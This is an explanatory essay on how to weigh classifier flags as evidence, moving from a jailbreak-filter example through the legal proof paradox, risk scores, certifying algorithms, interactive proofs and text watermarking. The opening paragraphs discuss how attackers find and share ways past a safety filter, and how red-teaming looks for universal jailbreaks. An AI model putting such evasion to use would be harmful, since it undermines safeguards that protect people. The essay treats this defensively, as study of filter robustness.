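Suppose a filter catches 95% of the attacks in a test. If each new attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once. The real risk may be higher, because the missed 5% could all be attacks of one kind that the filter never catches. Anyone who finds that kind could then get through every time and share the method with others.

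This also makes a no less reassuring. In the rare-harm filter example, a no made harm about ten times less likely. If someone has a method that always evades the filter, the detection rate for them is zero, and a no leaves the odds of harm unchanged. A cap on false positives still holds, because false positives come from honest users, but the detection rate measured at that cap applies only to attacks like those in the test.

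Developers therefore ask people to attack the filter, a practice called red-teaming. Cunningham and colleagues' red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the January 2026 system. They found one serious weakness but no method that worked on all eight test questions. Nobody in the bounty programme had found such a method for an earlier version either, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and substantial effort.

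A result like this is evidence of how much work an attack takes, but it depends on who was trying and can't be used to estimate the share of future attackers who will fail. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones take enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

The safety margin also helps because a trick that gets a request slightly past the boundary will usually let through only a request in the margin, which is very likely harmless, while the dangerous requests stay blocked. Anthropic therefore has a reason to flag some requests it believes are innocent, although the people who made them gain nothing from being flagged.

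Anthropic also tries to make repeated attempts expensive. According to its help page, it charges for requests that its biology filter blocks before the model has answered, to disrupt coordinated attacks. Honest users are also charged when the filter makes a mistake, so Anthropic limits the charge to the categories, not including cybersecurity, where it says its false positive rates are lowest.

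## Whether a high probability is enough to act against someone

Under the cost rule, the source of a claim's probability does not matter. Many philosophers and legal scholars think it should, because some evidence can make a person's guilt very probable without justifying a conviction.

### The prison yard and the Blue Bus

One hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack a guard. Security footage shows one prisoner standing against the wall and refusing to join in, but nobody can tell who it is. Hank was in the yard, so the probability that he attacked the guard is 99%. There is no other evidence against him.

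Most people would not convict Hank. Suppose instead that nobody knows how many prisoners took part, and an eyewitness whose testimony is 95% likely to be right says that Hank hit the guard. Most people would then convict him, even though the chance that he is innocent is greater. If courts convicted 100 prisoners on testimony like this, about five would be innocent, compared with one if they convicted everyone in the yard.

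This is puzzling only if the jury has the statistic in one case and the witness in the other. If it had both, and the witness were right 95% of the time, Bayes' rule would put the probability of guilt at about 99.95%, and that higher probability would explain why people prefer the case with the witness.

Philosophers call the puzzle the proof paradox. The 99% figure is bare statistical evidence, which is evidence only that a person belongs to a group in which most members have a property.

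The puzzle also arises in civil cases, where a claim only has to be more probable than not. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two lawsuits over a bus that caused harm. In one, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time says that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts accept the witness, but they typically won't hold the company liable on its market share alone. *Legal evidence and knowledge* starts from a 1902 ruling in which Maine's highest court required "evidence other than a majority of chances". Mock jurors showed the same reluctance in a 1992 experiment, as Ross notes in *Recent work on the proof paradox*.

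### What the statistic might lack

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in 1986 that good evidence is causally linked to the fact it supports. The witness says the bus was blue because she saw a blue bus. The company's market share had no such link to the accident.

This works less well for the prison yard. If Hank attacked the guard, his attack is one of the reasons there were 99 attackers and not 98, so the statistic has a causal link to his guilt. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, raise another problem. If the witness was mistaken, no blue bus caused her testimony, so a jury would have to know whether the bus was blue before it could tell whether her testimony was the right kind of evidence.

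Enoch and colleagues instead ask whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. (Statisticians use "sensitivity" differently, to mean the detection rate.) Suppose you hold a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The draw has taken place, but you haven't seen the result. You would believe you had lost even if you had won, so your belief is not sensitive, and most people would say you don't know you lost. If you then read the winning numbers in a newspaper, you do know, even though newspapers sometimes misprint them.

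The same test distinguishes Hank's two cases. If he had refused to join in, there would have been 98 attackers, and a jury willing to convict on a 99% probability of guilt would still have convicted him on 98%. But the eyewitness probably would not have accused him.

Ross points out that a false verdict can never be sensitive, since the court reached it even though it was false. Yet a jury that believes several convincing witnesses who all happen to be wrong has arguably done its job. Enoch and colleagues reply that any evidence can fail the sensitivity test when it misleads, but bare statistics fail it even when they lead to the right verdict.

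Other philosophers ask whether a belief is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. Hank could easily have been the prisoner by the wall, so a belief in his guilt is unsafe. Pardo (2026), in *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof*, thinks safety is the better guide to the strength of evidence. He describes a witness whom only an elaborate disguise could have fooled. If a disguise is the most likely way for her identification to be wrong, the identification is not sensitive, because she would have said the same about a disguised impostor. But nobody was likely to use such a disguise, so her evidence is safe and strong. Safety has the same problem with false verdicts as sensitivity. Philosophers usually count what actually happened as the nearest possibility, which makes any false belief unsafe.

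Martin Smith's account avoids that problem. Evidence gives a claim what Smith calls normic support if we would need a special explanation for the claim turning out to be false. If Hank turns out to be innocent, we need no special explanation, because one of the 100 had to be innocent. But if clear footage shows Hank hitting the guard and he turns out to be innocent, we need to explain the footage. Perhaps a guard tampered with it. A jury can apply this test without knowing whether Hank is guilty.

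The test may be too strict. Smith concludes that a DNA match alone doesn't pass it, because two people's profiles occasionally match by chance. Ross reports a worry that fingerprints would then fail too. Enoch and colleagues also object that saying what calls for an explanation is at least as hard as saying what makes evidence good.

Sarah Moss argues that legal proof requires knowledge, but that the knowledge can be about a probability. To find against the Blue Bus Company, a jury must know that the company is probably liable. To know this, the jury must be able to rule out certain ways of being wrong, including the possibility that this accident is an exception to the statistic, and it can't do that using the company's market share.

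Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, rejects this account because it depends on a moral norm about keeping such exceptions in mind. Someone who doesn't accept the norm has no reason to accept the conclusion about proof. Pardo objects that the account is unfair to the person who sues. A jury might reasonably find her explanation of the accident better than the company's, but she would still lose if the jury didn't know that the company was probably liable.

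The remaining option is to accept that the probability is enough. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, argues that statistics alone should be able to support a criminal conviction or a civil ruling. It points out that critics of statistical evidence seldom claim that it makes verdicts less accurate. On this view, people who would convict on the witness's word should also convict Hank.

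But a prosecutor could then convict all 100 prisoners while knowing that one of them is innocent. Courts could also use statistics about race or sex, which would expose innocent members of some groups to a higher risk of conviction. These objections don't apply to every statistic, and refusing to use one can also be unjust. Ross (2021), in *Justice in epistemic gaps*, argues that courts can seriously wrong an injured person by demanding evidence that nobody could have. For example, when people harmed by a carcinogenic drug could no longer tell which company had made the doses they took, some American courts divided the liability among the manufacturers by market share. Most people refuse to hold the Blue Bus Company liable on similar evidence.

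Pardo denies that there is a paradox. The puzzle depends on the assumptions that a 70% market share gives the evidence a strength of 70% and that the civil standard of proof is a 50% threshold. He argues that American juries instead compare the two sides' explanations, and that the Blue Bus story leaves out too much for anyone to make that comparison. American case law also draws no general line between statistical and other evidence. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court allowed individual plaintiffs to prove their claims with a group average.

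Pardo's reply weakens any argument that relies on what courts do. It is less useful to a school or bank that must decide with only a probability as evidence.

### Accuracy and incentives

Even if the evidence against Hank lacks something, it doesn't follow that a court should care. Enoch and colleagues ask which of two criminal justice systems you would choose for your children. System A convicts only on evidence that meets some philosophical standard, such as sensitivity. System B has no such requirement, but it convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose System B and consider a preference for A a kind of fetishism about knowledge.

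They therefore defend the law's suspicion of statistics on practical grounds, adapting an argument by the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico. The threat of punishment deters people only if their actions affect how likely they are to be punished. Suppose that 98% of the people at a stadium got in without paying, and John is deciding whether to buy a ticket. If courts convict on the statistic, they will convict John whether he pays or not, so the threat of punishment gives him no reason to pay. The court would have convicted him even if he had paid, which is why the verdict is not sensitive and also why the incentive fails.

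A school could make the same mistake. If AI wrote 98% of the essays students submitted and the school punished every student on that basis, no student would gain anything by writing their own.

Ross replies that John could keep his ticket as proof, and that a bus company could install GPS trackers. The incentive argument doesn't cover every statistic. An innocent man whose DNA happens to match a murderer's doesn't know this in advance, so the possibility of a match gives him no reason to commit a crime. Enoch and colleagues accept this limit, and see no practical reason for the law to treat a statistic differently from other evidence when using it doesn't harm incentives.

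### From verdicts to loans

Banks, hospitals and local governments also make decisions about individuals, often with the help of an algorithm that predicts something about them. A recent argument in philosophy, the Merit Argument, extends the suspicion of bare statistics to these decisions. Applied to a loan, it goes like this:

1. If a bank should lend to an applicant who will repay, then being someone who will repay is what merits the loan.
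2. If that is what merits the loan, the bank must be justified in believing that this applicant will repay when it decides to lend to her.
3. Purely statistical evidence doesn't justify that belief.
4. A bank that has only an algorithm's purely statistical evidence therefore can't meet the requirement.
5. So banks should not allocate loans on such evidence alone.

Step 2 rests on an analogy with blame. The philosopher Lara Buchak observes that we don't blame people in proportion to the probability that they did something wrong. If you think it 60% likely that Jane stole your bike, you decide whether she did it and, if so, blame her according to how bad the theft was, rather than giving her 60% of the blame. In another of Buchak's examples, your phone disappears from a room that contained only Jake and Barbara, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. That makes it about 91%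 likely that Jake took it, but he could fairly protest that you know nothing about him in particular.

Step 3 relies on the explanations in the last two sections. They differ on what bare statistics lack, but most imply that something is missing. Anyone who thinks that a high enough probability always justifies belief will reject this step.

The analogy behind step 2 is weaker than it looks, because lending can be a matter of degree. A bank can charge a riskier applicant more interest or lend her less without settling whether she will repay. The requirement also gives bad results when a missed case does great harm. Suppose a county's algorithm finds that 3 in 10 children with records like Hannah's suffer mistreatment. Nobody is justified in believing Hannah is one of them, so under the requirement the county has no grounds to send a case worker. Under the cost rule it should probably send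 one, since a needless visit does far less harm than leaving a child in danger. At 9 in 10 the case for a visit would be overwhelming, but the evidence would still be purely statistical.

Defenders of the Merit Argument also have to answer the objection from System B. Suppose an algorithm refuses 5 of every 100 applicants who would have repaid, and loan officers who interview everyone refuse 10. Defenders can reply that a decision about merit isn't just a bet, and that people are entitled to a judgment based on the right kind of evidence. But the five extra people the loan officers refuse also merit loans, and better evidence about the other applicants doesn't help them.

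The argument is more persuasive if it concludes only that relying on purely statistical evidence is a reason against using a procedure, and that gains in accuracy or speed can outweigh this reason. A hospital with too few eye specialists could then still use an algorithm to screen its patients. The argument is strongest for punishment, because a decision to punish expresses blame.

### Risk scores and DNA matches

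Schmidt and colleagues use Smith's test to distinguish between two programs that American courts have relied on. One is COMPAS, which predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. A judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison partly because COMPAS rated him a high risk. The program uses 137 pieces of information about an offender's record and life to compare him with people who have similar features. If Loomis had committed no more crimes, that would have needed no special explanation, because some people in every high-risk group don't reoffend. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the score is bare statistical evidence and can't justify a harsher sentence.

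They contrast this with a mother's testimony that her son has been taking harder drugs and getting into more trouble for years. If he suddenly stopped, we would look for an explanation, such as a religious conversion or a new relationship. They count her testimony as evidence about him as an individual.

However, they give no evidence that relatives predict crime more accurately than COMPAS, which is right about 65% to 70% of the time. A judge who replaced the COMPAS score with a mother's opinion might be choosing the less accurate prediction.

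The other program, TrueAllele, compares DNA samples. Martell Chubbs was convicted in 2016 of a murder committed in 1977, and only a DNA match connected him to it. TrueAllele calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable if the DNA was his than if it came from an unrelated Black person. Schmidt and colleagues assume that any of the roughly 800,000 Black men who lived in California in 1977 might have been the murderer. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the DNA came from someone else is then about 1 in 2 trillion.

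By Smith's reasoning, even this DNA match is bare statistical evidence, because a chance match is only very improbable and needs no special explanation. Schmidt and colleagues disagree. If Chubbs left the DNA, a single fact about him explains both his profile in the database and the profile from the crime scene. If someone else left it, the two profiles have separate causes and match by an enormous coincidence. The first explanation is better, and they argue that evidence always gives normic support to the claim that best explains it.

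It isn't clear that this avoids relying on probability, since a coincidence is a bad explanation largely because it is improbable. The estimated chance of a random match also matters a great deal. The laboratory that first analysed the sample put it at 1 in 10,000, which, with the same 800,000 possible suspects, would make it only about 1.2% likely that the DNA was Chubbs's. Schmidt and colleagues note that TrueAllele's figure differs from the laboratory's, but assume for their argument that TrueAllele was right.

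Sensitivity explains the contrast more simply. The DNA would most probably not have matched Chubbs if someone else had left it, whereas most of Loomis's 137 answers could have been the same even if he would never reoffend.

### Whether a flag is bare statistical evidence

In one sense, every classifier's output is statistical. A calibrated score of 90% places a case in a group where 90% of the cases are truly yes. The Merit Argument treats such scores as bare statistics for this reason. But the eyewitness's testimony also belongs to a group, one in which 95% of the testimony is right. A better test is whether the classifier's input depends on the fact in question.

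A bank may refuse an applicant a loan because a score based on her age, job and marital status predicts that she will default. If she were going to repay, those facts would probably be the same, and so would the score. Her credit history would be more likely to differ, because it partly reflects how careful she is. Loan scores can therefore be more or less sensitive to whether an applicant will repay, depending on what goes into them.

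An AI-text detector bases its output on the essay itself. If the student had written the essay, the words would have been different, and a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would most probably have output no. Its flag is therefore more like an eyewitness's testimony than like Hank's presence in the prison yard. The same is true of a program that looks for eye disease in a photograph of the patient's retina, since a healthy retina would have produced a different photograph. The Merit Argument wrongly groups such programs with the prison yard case.

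But whether a flag is sensitive depends on the student. Suppose one student writes in a plain, regular style, and the detector flags 60% of the essays she writes herself. If she had written this essay herself, the detector would probably still have flagged it, so the flag is not sensitive, although a flag from the same detector on a classmate's essay is.

A flag on her essay is also much weaker evidence. With the 90% detection rate used earlier, its likelihood ratio is only 1.5, compared with 90 for a typical student. At the school where AI wrote a tenth of the essays, the probability that AI wrote her flagged essay is only 14%, compared with 91% for a typical student's.

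Bayes' rule already protects her here if the school knows and uses her own false positive rate. (Choosing between her rate and the average is another form of the reference class problem.) The proof paradox arises when the base rate is high. If AI wrote 95% of the essays at her school, the probability that it wrote hers was 95% before the flag and is about 97% after it. That is above the 95% cutoff for an accusation in the earlier example, but the flag added only about two percentage points. She is in nearly the same position as Hank, because she would probably have been accused even if she had written her own essay.

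| Evidence | Probability that the claim is true | Would the same evidence probably exist if the claim were false? |
|---|---|---|
| Hank was in the yard | 99% | Yes |
| Flag on a typical student, a tenth of essays AI-written | 91% | No |
| Flag on the often-flagged student, a tenth of essays AI-written | 14% | Yes |
| Flag on the often-flagged student, 95% of essays AI-written | 97% | Yes |
| Flag from the filter for rare harm described earlier | 1.8% | No |

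The last row shows that sensitivity isn't enough either. The filter would almost certainly have passed the exchange if it had been harmless, yet its flag is still probably wrong. A school needs a high probability before it punishes a student, and it should also check how much of that probability comes from the student's own essay and how much from what other students do.

### Reliable for the wrong reasons

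Some philosophers think that a classifier's track record can justify believing its outputs. This view is based on reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process with a high probability of producing true beliefs. For example, you can be justified in trusting a reliable thermometer without knowing how it works.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the idea to computers in 2018 and called it computational reliabilism. They argue that people can be justified in trusting a program whose inner workings nobody can follow, as long as it is reliable in the setting where they use it. Good results on a test set may not be enough to show that it is reliable. Other evidence can come from a history of successful use, checks that the program still works when conditions vary, and the support of experts in the field.

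Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that an algorithm deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Reliability is not enough for this, because the algorithm must also give right answers for the right reasons and keep giving them when circumstances change slightly. Suppose you look at a clock at 8:14, and it happens to have stopped at 8:14. Your belief about the time is true, and you had good reason to trust the clock, but you don't know the time, because you were right by luck.

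The main example of an algorithm that fails to do this is a real type of program from the Covid-19 pandemic, which looked for the disease in chest X-rays. Its developers took X-rays of patients without Covid from one collection and those of patients with Covid from another. The collections also differed in irrelevant ways, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. The program learned to use these differences, and it did very well on test images from the same two collections because they had the same differences.

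In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues created images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients' X-rays, and a program that detects Covid from chest X-rays did worse on them. So even when such a program correctly detects Covid, its answer may be unsafe, because the answer might still have been yes if the same patient had been healthy and in the same position.

A reliabilist can agree that nobody should have trusted this program, because its accuracy would have fallen at a hospital that positioned patients differently, and computational reliabilism requires a program to be accurate where people use it. The two views differ when a shortcut keeps working. Vandenburgh describes a program that distinguishes gulls from warblers by checking whether there is water in the picture. If 95% of the birds appear against their usual background, the program is 95% accurate, and it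 stays that accurate as long as the birds' habits don't change. A reliabilist who considers 95% high enough has no further objection, but Vandenburgh does, because the program would have called a correctly identified gull a warbler if the gull had been standing on land.

Vandenburgh allows irrelevant features to affect a program's internal calculations, as long as they never change its answer. The program also doesn't have to withstand every possible trick. A person can recognise a barn even though someone could, in principle, build a convincing fake. But in an area full of fake barns, someone who happens to look at a real one doesn't know that it is real. Similarly, a program that mistakes SARS for Covid can give doctors knowledge where SARS is very rare, but where SARS is common, even a correct yes doesn't give them knowledge, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead.

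Requiring knowledge may be too demanding for decisions such as whether to give a patient a second scan, where a fairly reliable program can be worth using regardless of which features it uses. The requirement makes more sense when the decision could harm someone, because a program that relies on a shortcut makes its mistakes on the same kinds of cases. The bird program misclassifies 5% of birds overall, but it misclassifies every warbler near water. An AI-text detector that relies on simple vocabulary could be right about 99% of essays and still repeatedly flag the same few honest students.

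## Asking for a witness that can be checked

A detector's good track record doesn't help the few honest students it keeps flagging. If each flag came with a witness, someone could check that witness.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes how ordinary software can provide a witness that can be checked. A conventional program takes an input x and returns an answer y. A certifying algorithm also returns a witness w. A second, much simpler program, the checker, reads all three and accepts only if w proves that y is the right answer for x. The user has to trust the checker but not the program that found the answer. According to Mehlhorn's slides, also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, the owner could keep that program secret and publish only the checker.

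The user must also be able to understand why w proves y. A written explanation usually doesn't qualify as a witness, because a language model can write a convincing one for a wrong answer.

### Splitting enemies into two groups

Suppose a teacher has a list of which students are enemies and wants to split the class into two groups with no enemies in the same group. A conventional program outputs only yes or no, depending on whether this is possible. A certifying program also outputs a witness. If the answer is yes, the witness is the split, and if it is no, the witness is a ring of an odd number of students, each an enemy of the next.

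Suppose four students form four pairs of enemies: Ana and Ben, Ben and Cara, Cara and Dan, and Dan and Ana. The program answers yes and puts Ana and Cara in one group and Ben and Dan in the other. The checker goes through the four pairs and finds that each is split between the groups.

If Eve joins the ring between Dan and Ana, so that she is enemies with both and they are no longer enemies with each other, the program answers no and returns the ring Ana, Ben, Cara, Dan, Eve. If Ana is in group 1, Ben must be in group 2, Cara in 1, Dan in 2 and Eve in 1, which puts Eve in the same group as her enemy Ana. The groups have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of people. The checker confirms that each neighbouring pair is on the teacher's list, that the ring closes and that its length is odd.

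In a school with 5,000 pairs of enemies, a user can still verify a no with five look-ups if the program supplies a five-person ring, but verifying a yes means checking all 5,000 pairs. The program can always find a witness because of a theorem that every class without a valid split contains an odd ring. The user doesn't need to know that theorem, because this particular ring rules out a split whether or not the theorem is true.

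Finding the witness takes little extra work. The program puts one student in group 1, that student's enemies in group 2, their enemies in group 1, and so on, and records who caused each placement. If two enemies end up in the same group, it traces both placements back until the trails meet. The two trails and the pair of enemies form an odd ring.

If the checker rejects, either the answer or the witness is wrong, and the user can't tell which. If it accepts, the answer is justified only for the input as given. For example, if the teacher wrongly listed Eve and Ana as enemies, the ring proves that the list allows no split, but the real class may allow one.

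### The wrong no in LEDA

Mehlhorn and his colleague Stefan Näher adopted this approach after a mistake in LEDA, their library of programs for working with networks and shapes. A program added to LEDA in 1991 tested whether a network is planar, meaning it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. The program followed an algorithm that mathematicians had proved correct, and its developers had tried it on a few networks.

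In 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a network that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it with no crossings. They needed some days to find the bug. Neumann, Rizkallah and Schmidt say in *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* that the bug had gone undetected through years of intensive use.

The researcher's drawing was a witness that the right answer was yes. LEDA supplied a drawing whenever it answered yes, so a user could have spotted a wrong yes. It gave no evidence when it answered no, and users accepted that answer partly because they knew the underlying algorithm was correct.

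Mehlhorn and Näher then added a witness for "no" answers too. Every non-planar network contains one of two patterns, possibly with extra points along the lines. The first is five points all joined to each other, and the second is three points each joined to the same three others. When the program answers "no", it now points to the pattern it found. An early version found the pattern by removing each line in turn and putting it back only if the remaining network was planar. This was much slower than the original test, and a version about as fast as that test took longer to develop.

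Checkers can have bugs too. Until 2011, Mehlhorn's reason for trusting them was that they are so simple. His group has since used proof software to verify several checkers and found that one of LEDA's was incomplete.

### Why a no is often harder to show

The two-group problem is unusual because both answers have short witnesses. Many claims have one only for yes. For example, a program can show that a file contains a forbidden instruction by pointing to the line. If the program answers that the file contains none, the checker has to search the whole file or verify a proof that covers every line.

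Searching for a forbidden instruction is easy if it is a fixed string of characters, but much harder if it could be in another language, in code or spread over several paragraphs, because nobody can list everything to search for. If one line in 10,000 is forbidden, a reader who checks a random sample of 300 lines has a 3% chance of finding it. A clean sample is therefore evidence that few lines are forbidden, but it can't show that none are.

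NP is the class of problems in which every yes has a short witness that a program can check quickly. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that requires no witness for a no. One problem in NP is whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The witness for a yes is a choice of values that satisfies them all. For a no, Mehlhorn suggests a step-by-step derivation of a contradiction, but for some sets of conditions the shortest derivation of the standard kind is far too long to write down.

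When the question is whether AI wrote an essay, a no is sometimes easier to justify than a yes. A copy published before language models could write essays is excellent evidence that a person wrote the essay, but a student who wrote one last week has no such copy.

Pointing to a witness also proves only what the checker checks. In the audit of refusals described earlier, the rule could have pointed to a stock phrase in all four answers that it wrongly flagged.

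### Proof by question and answer

Some claims that have no known short witness can still be proved through a series of questions. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier who has much less computing power and chooses some of the questions at random. Such a proof has two properties:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it with high probability.
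- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it with more than a small probability, called the soundness error.

Shu and colleagues give the example of a prover who claims that two networks differ by more than the names of their points. If only the names differed, a list matching the old names to the new ones would be a witness to that. Nobody knows of a short, easily checked kind of witness that exists for every pair of networks that differ by more than names.

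The verifier secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles the names of its points and asks the prover which network it came from. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, because the shuffled copy could have come from either. A prover that falsely claims the networks differ therefore answers correctly in all 20 rounds with a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million.

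A soundness error resembles a false positive rate but is a much stronger guarantee, because it applies to every false claim separately, even when the prover is trying to deceive the verifier. The probabilities can also be multiplied across rounds, because the verifier makes a fresh random choice in each one. Multiplying the error rates of two essay detectors could be wrong, because the detectors may share their mistakes.

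The base rate still matters. If only 1 in 100,000 such claims is true, a claim that passes 20 rounds is about 91% likely to be true. The verifier can run more rounds, and a claim that passes 30 is more than 99.99% likely to be true.

### Models that prove their answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to language models. A Self-Proving Model gives an answer and then tries to prove it to a fixed checker written by hand.

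Researchers trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and a witness is the pair −1 and 3, because (−1 × 84) + (3 × 30) = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides this sum, so it can't be larger than 6. The checker does the sum and confirms that 6 divides both numbers. It never accepts a wrong answer, so its soundness error is zero.

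| What the model learned from | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Answers and witnesses | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then practice with the checker | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, witnesses and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The best prover left 4% of its answers unproved. Since 1.4% of all its answers were wrong, the other 2.6% were right answers with a faulty witness. So only about a third of the failed proofs came with wrong answers.

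The 96% is an average over one set of number pairs and could be lower on others, but the checker would still reject every wrong answer. The user would see a drop as more rejections, whereas an ordinary classifier can become less accurate on new cases without anyone noticing.

The main limitation is that each task needs its own checker. Amit and colleagues' training methods also produce a separate model for each task. They chose a problem that a few lines of ordinary code can solve, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to supply witnesses but doesn't show that witnesses are useful for this problem.

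Large general-purpose models can produce proofs for many tasks, but not reliably. Shu and colleagues built 100 tasks in which the claim was always true and the model had to prove it to a checker. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, proved an average of 62. It had proved all 100, each within ten minutes, when given a worked solution. In eight of the tasks requiring several rounds of questions, it found the right method but failed for other reasons, such as mishandling the protocol. A model's failure to prove a claim is therefore weak evidence that the claim is false.

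### When a person does the checking

The classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops this assumption so that the verifier can be a person questioning an AI model.

Suppose that a check, if done correctly, passes a false claim with probability at most q, and that the person does it correctly with probability at least c. In the worst case, every botched check passes. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most

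1 − c(1 − q)

and multiplying these limits for all the checks gives the limit for the whole review. A true claim can fail too, because in each round the model has to give an adequate answer, with probability at least a, and the person has to check it correctly. The chance that a true claim passes n checks is therefore at least (a × c)ⁿ. Adding checks lowers both limits, so a review can be too long as well as too short.

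For example, suppose an AI model claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers. The reviewer could redo the whole multiplication, which Zhang and colleagues assume a person gets right 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product could be accepted up to 6.2% of the time. The reviewer could instead run a quick test based on random numbers, which a wrong product fails at least half the time. If the reviewer runs five of these tests, each correctly about 99% of the time, a wrong product is accepted at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time.

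These reliability figures are assumptions, and the comparison depends on them. If redoing the multiplication were somewhat easier, it would be more reliable than the five quick tests on true claims and nearly as reliable on false ones. Nobody has yet measured how reliably people perform such checks.

Random checks are much less effective when a claim can be false in only one place. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two sessions at once. If one requirement fails, a random check has a 1% chance of testing it. With a reviewer who does 90% of checks correctly, 332 random checks must pass before the upper bound on the chance of accepting a bad schedule falls below 5%. Checking every requirement once takes 100 checks and finds the problem at least 90% of the time.

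Some computations rely on many human judgments, such as a review of every passage in a long contract. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) prove in *How to Avoid Debate* that a verifier can spot-check these judgments if changing a small share of them would never change the result. The claim "no clause in this contract is harmful" doesn't meet that condition, because a single harmful clause would make it false.

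Questioning a model without prescribed checks gives no such guarantees. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could question Claude Sonnet 4.6 freely about its answers. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones, so acceptance had a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. On a harder exam, Haiku accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right.

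### Matched sources and matched files

Few everyday categories come with a mathematical proof, but some have a witness, an object that another person can inspect. For plagiarism, the witness is the source. A teacher can compare the two passages, and a match of 40 unusual words is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The teacher should also check that the source is older, that the student didn't credit it, and that both texts didn't copy a third. A similarity score without the source is not a witness, because it gives the teacher nothing to compare. A report of no match shows only that the database contained no matching text.

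For a known file, such as a piece of malware, the witness is an exact match. Programs usually compare short fingerprints instead of whole files. SHA-256, a standard method, assigns each file one of 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints. If a company compared a trillion harmless files with a list of a million forbidden ones, the chance of any accidental match would be far below one in a trillion trillion.

An exact match shows that the file is identical to one on the list, but not that it belongs there or that its owner knew what it contained. If the list is secret, the owner can't check the match.

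Changing a single pixel of an image completely changes its SHA-256 fingerprint. Some systems therefore use looser fingerprints that still match after resizing and small edits. A loose match depends on a similarity score and a threshold, so someone has to measure its false positive rate.

### Testing for a watermark

AI-written text normally has no source to match, but the company that runs the model can add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains the basic method. Before the model chooses each word, a secret key and the preceding words determine which next words to favour. The model picks those words slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a detector with the key can find it by counting the favoured words.

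Suppose the key favours half of all words at each step. A text of 200 words written without the key should contain about 100 favoured ones. If it contains 140, the test measures how surprising that is by dividing the excess by the standard deviation:

z = (140 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 40 / 7.07 = 5.7

The chance of a count at least this high in unmarked text is less than 1 in 100 million.

This calculation doesn't require a collection of human essays, because the randomness comes from the key. A student with a limited English vocabulary is no more likely than anyone else to choose the favoured words. The calculation assumes the 200 words are independent, so the detector shouldn't count a repeated phrase more than once.

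*TextSeal* (2026), which proposes a different watermark, uses a similar test to evaluate Google's watermark, SynthID-Text. Google's original method included a detector trained on examples, but *TextSeal* reports that this detector was much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The paper uses a test with a calculable error rate instead, because a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation.

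Real watermarks are often much fainter than the one in the example. Nemecek and colleagues added SynthID-Text to the output of two openly available models and set the detector to a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 39% of marked 200-token passages (a token is a word or part of one) and 56% to 59% of marked 400-token passages. At the same false positive rate, the threshold in the 200-word example would be 117 favoured words, and the detector would catch nearly every text as strongly marked as the one with 140.

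At 200 tokens, detecting the mark multiplies the odds that a text came from the watermarked model by 39, but failing to detect it reduces those odds by only about 40%. If a tenth of a school's essays came from the model, an essay without a detected mark would still have about a 6% chance of being one of them.

Detection was barely better than chance on computer code, with an AUROC of 0.55 for one model and 0.57 for the other. Code leaves the model little choice about the next word. More than a quarter of the programs were identical with and without the watermark. Android Authority repeats an example from Anthropic that shows the same problem in prose. If a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work has got as far as "Principia", the only accurate next word is "Mathematica".

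### Watermarks in use

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini apps since 2024. On August 2, 2026, EU rules began requiring AI companies to make their models' output detectable as AI-generated. Anthropic said it would use a version of SynthID-Text to watermark text from all Claude models released after that date. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) notes that by November 8, Anthropic's list of watermarked models also included the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. OpenAI also built a text watermark but decided not to release it. One reason it gave in 2024 was that even a low false positive rate would produce many wrong flags at scale.

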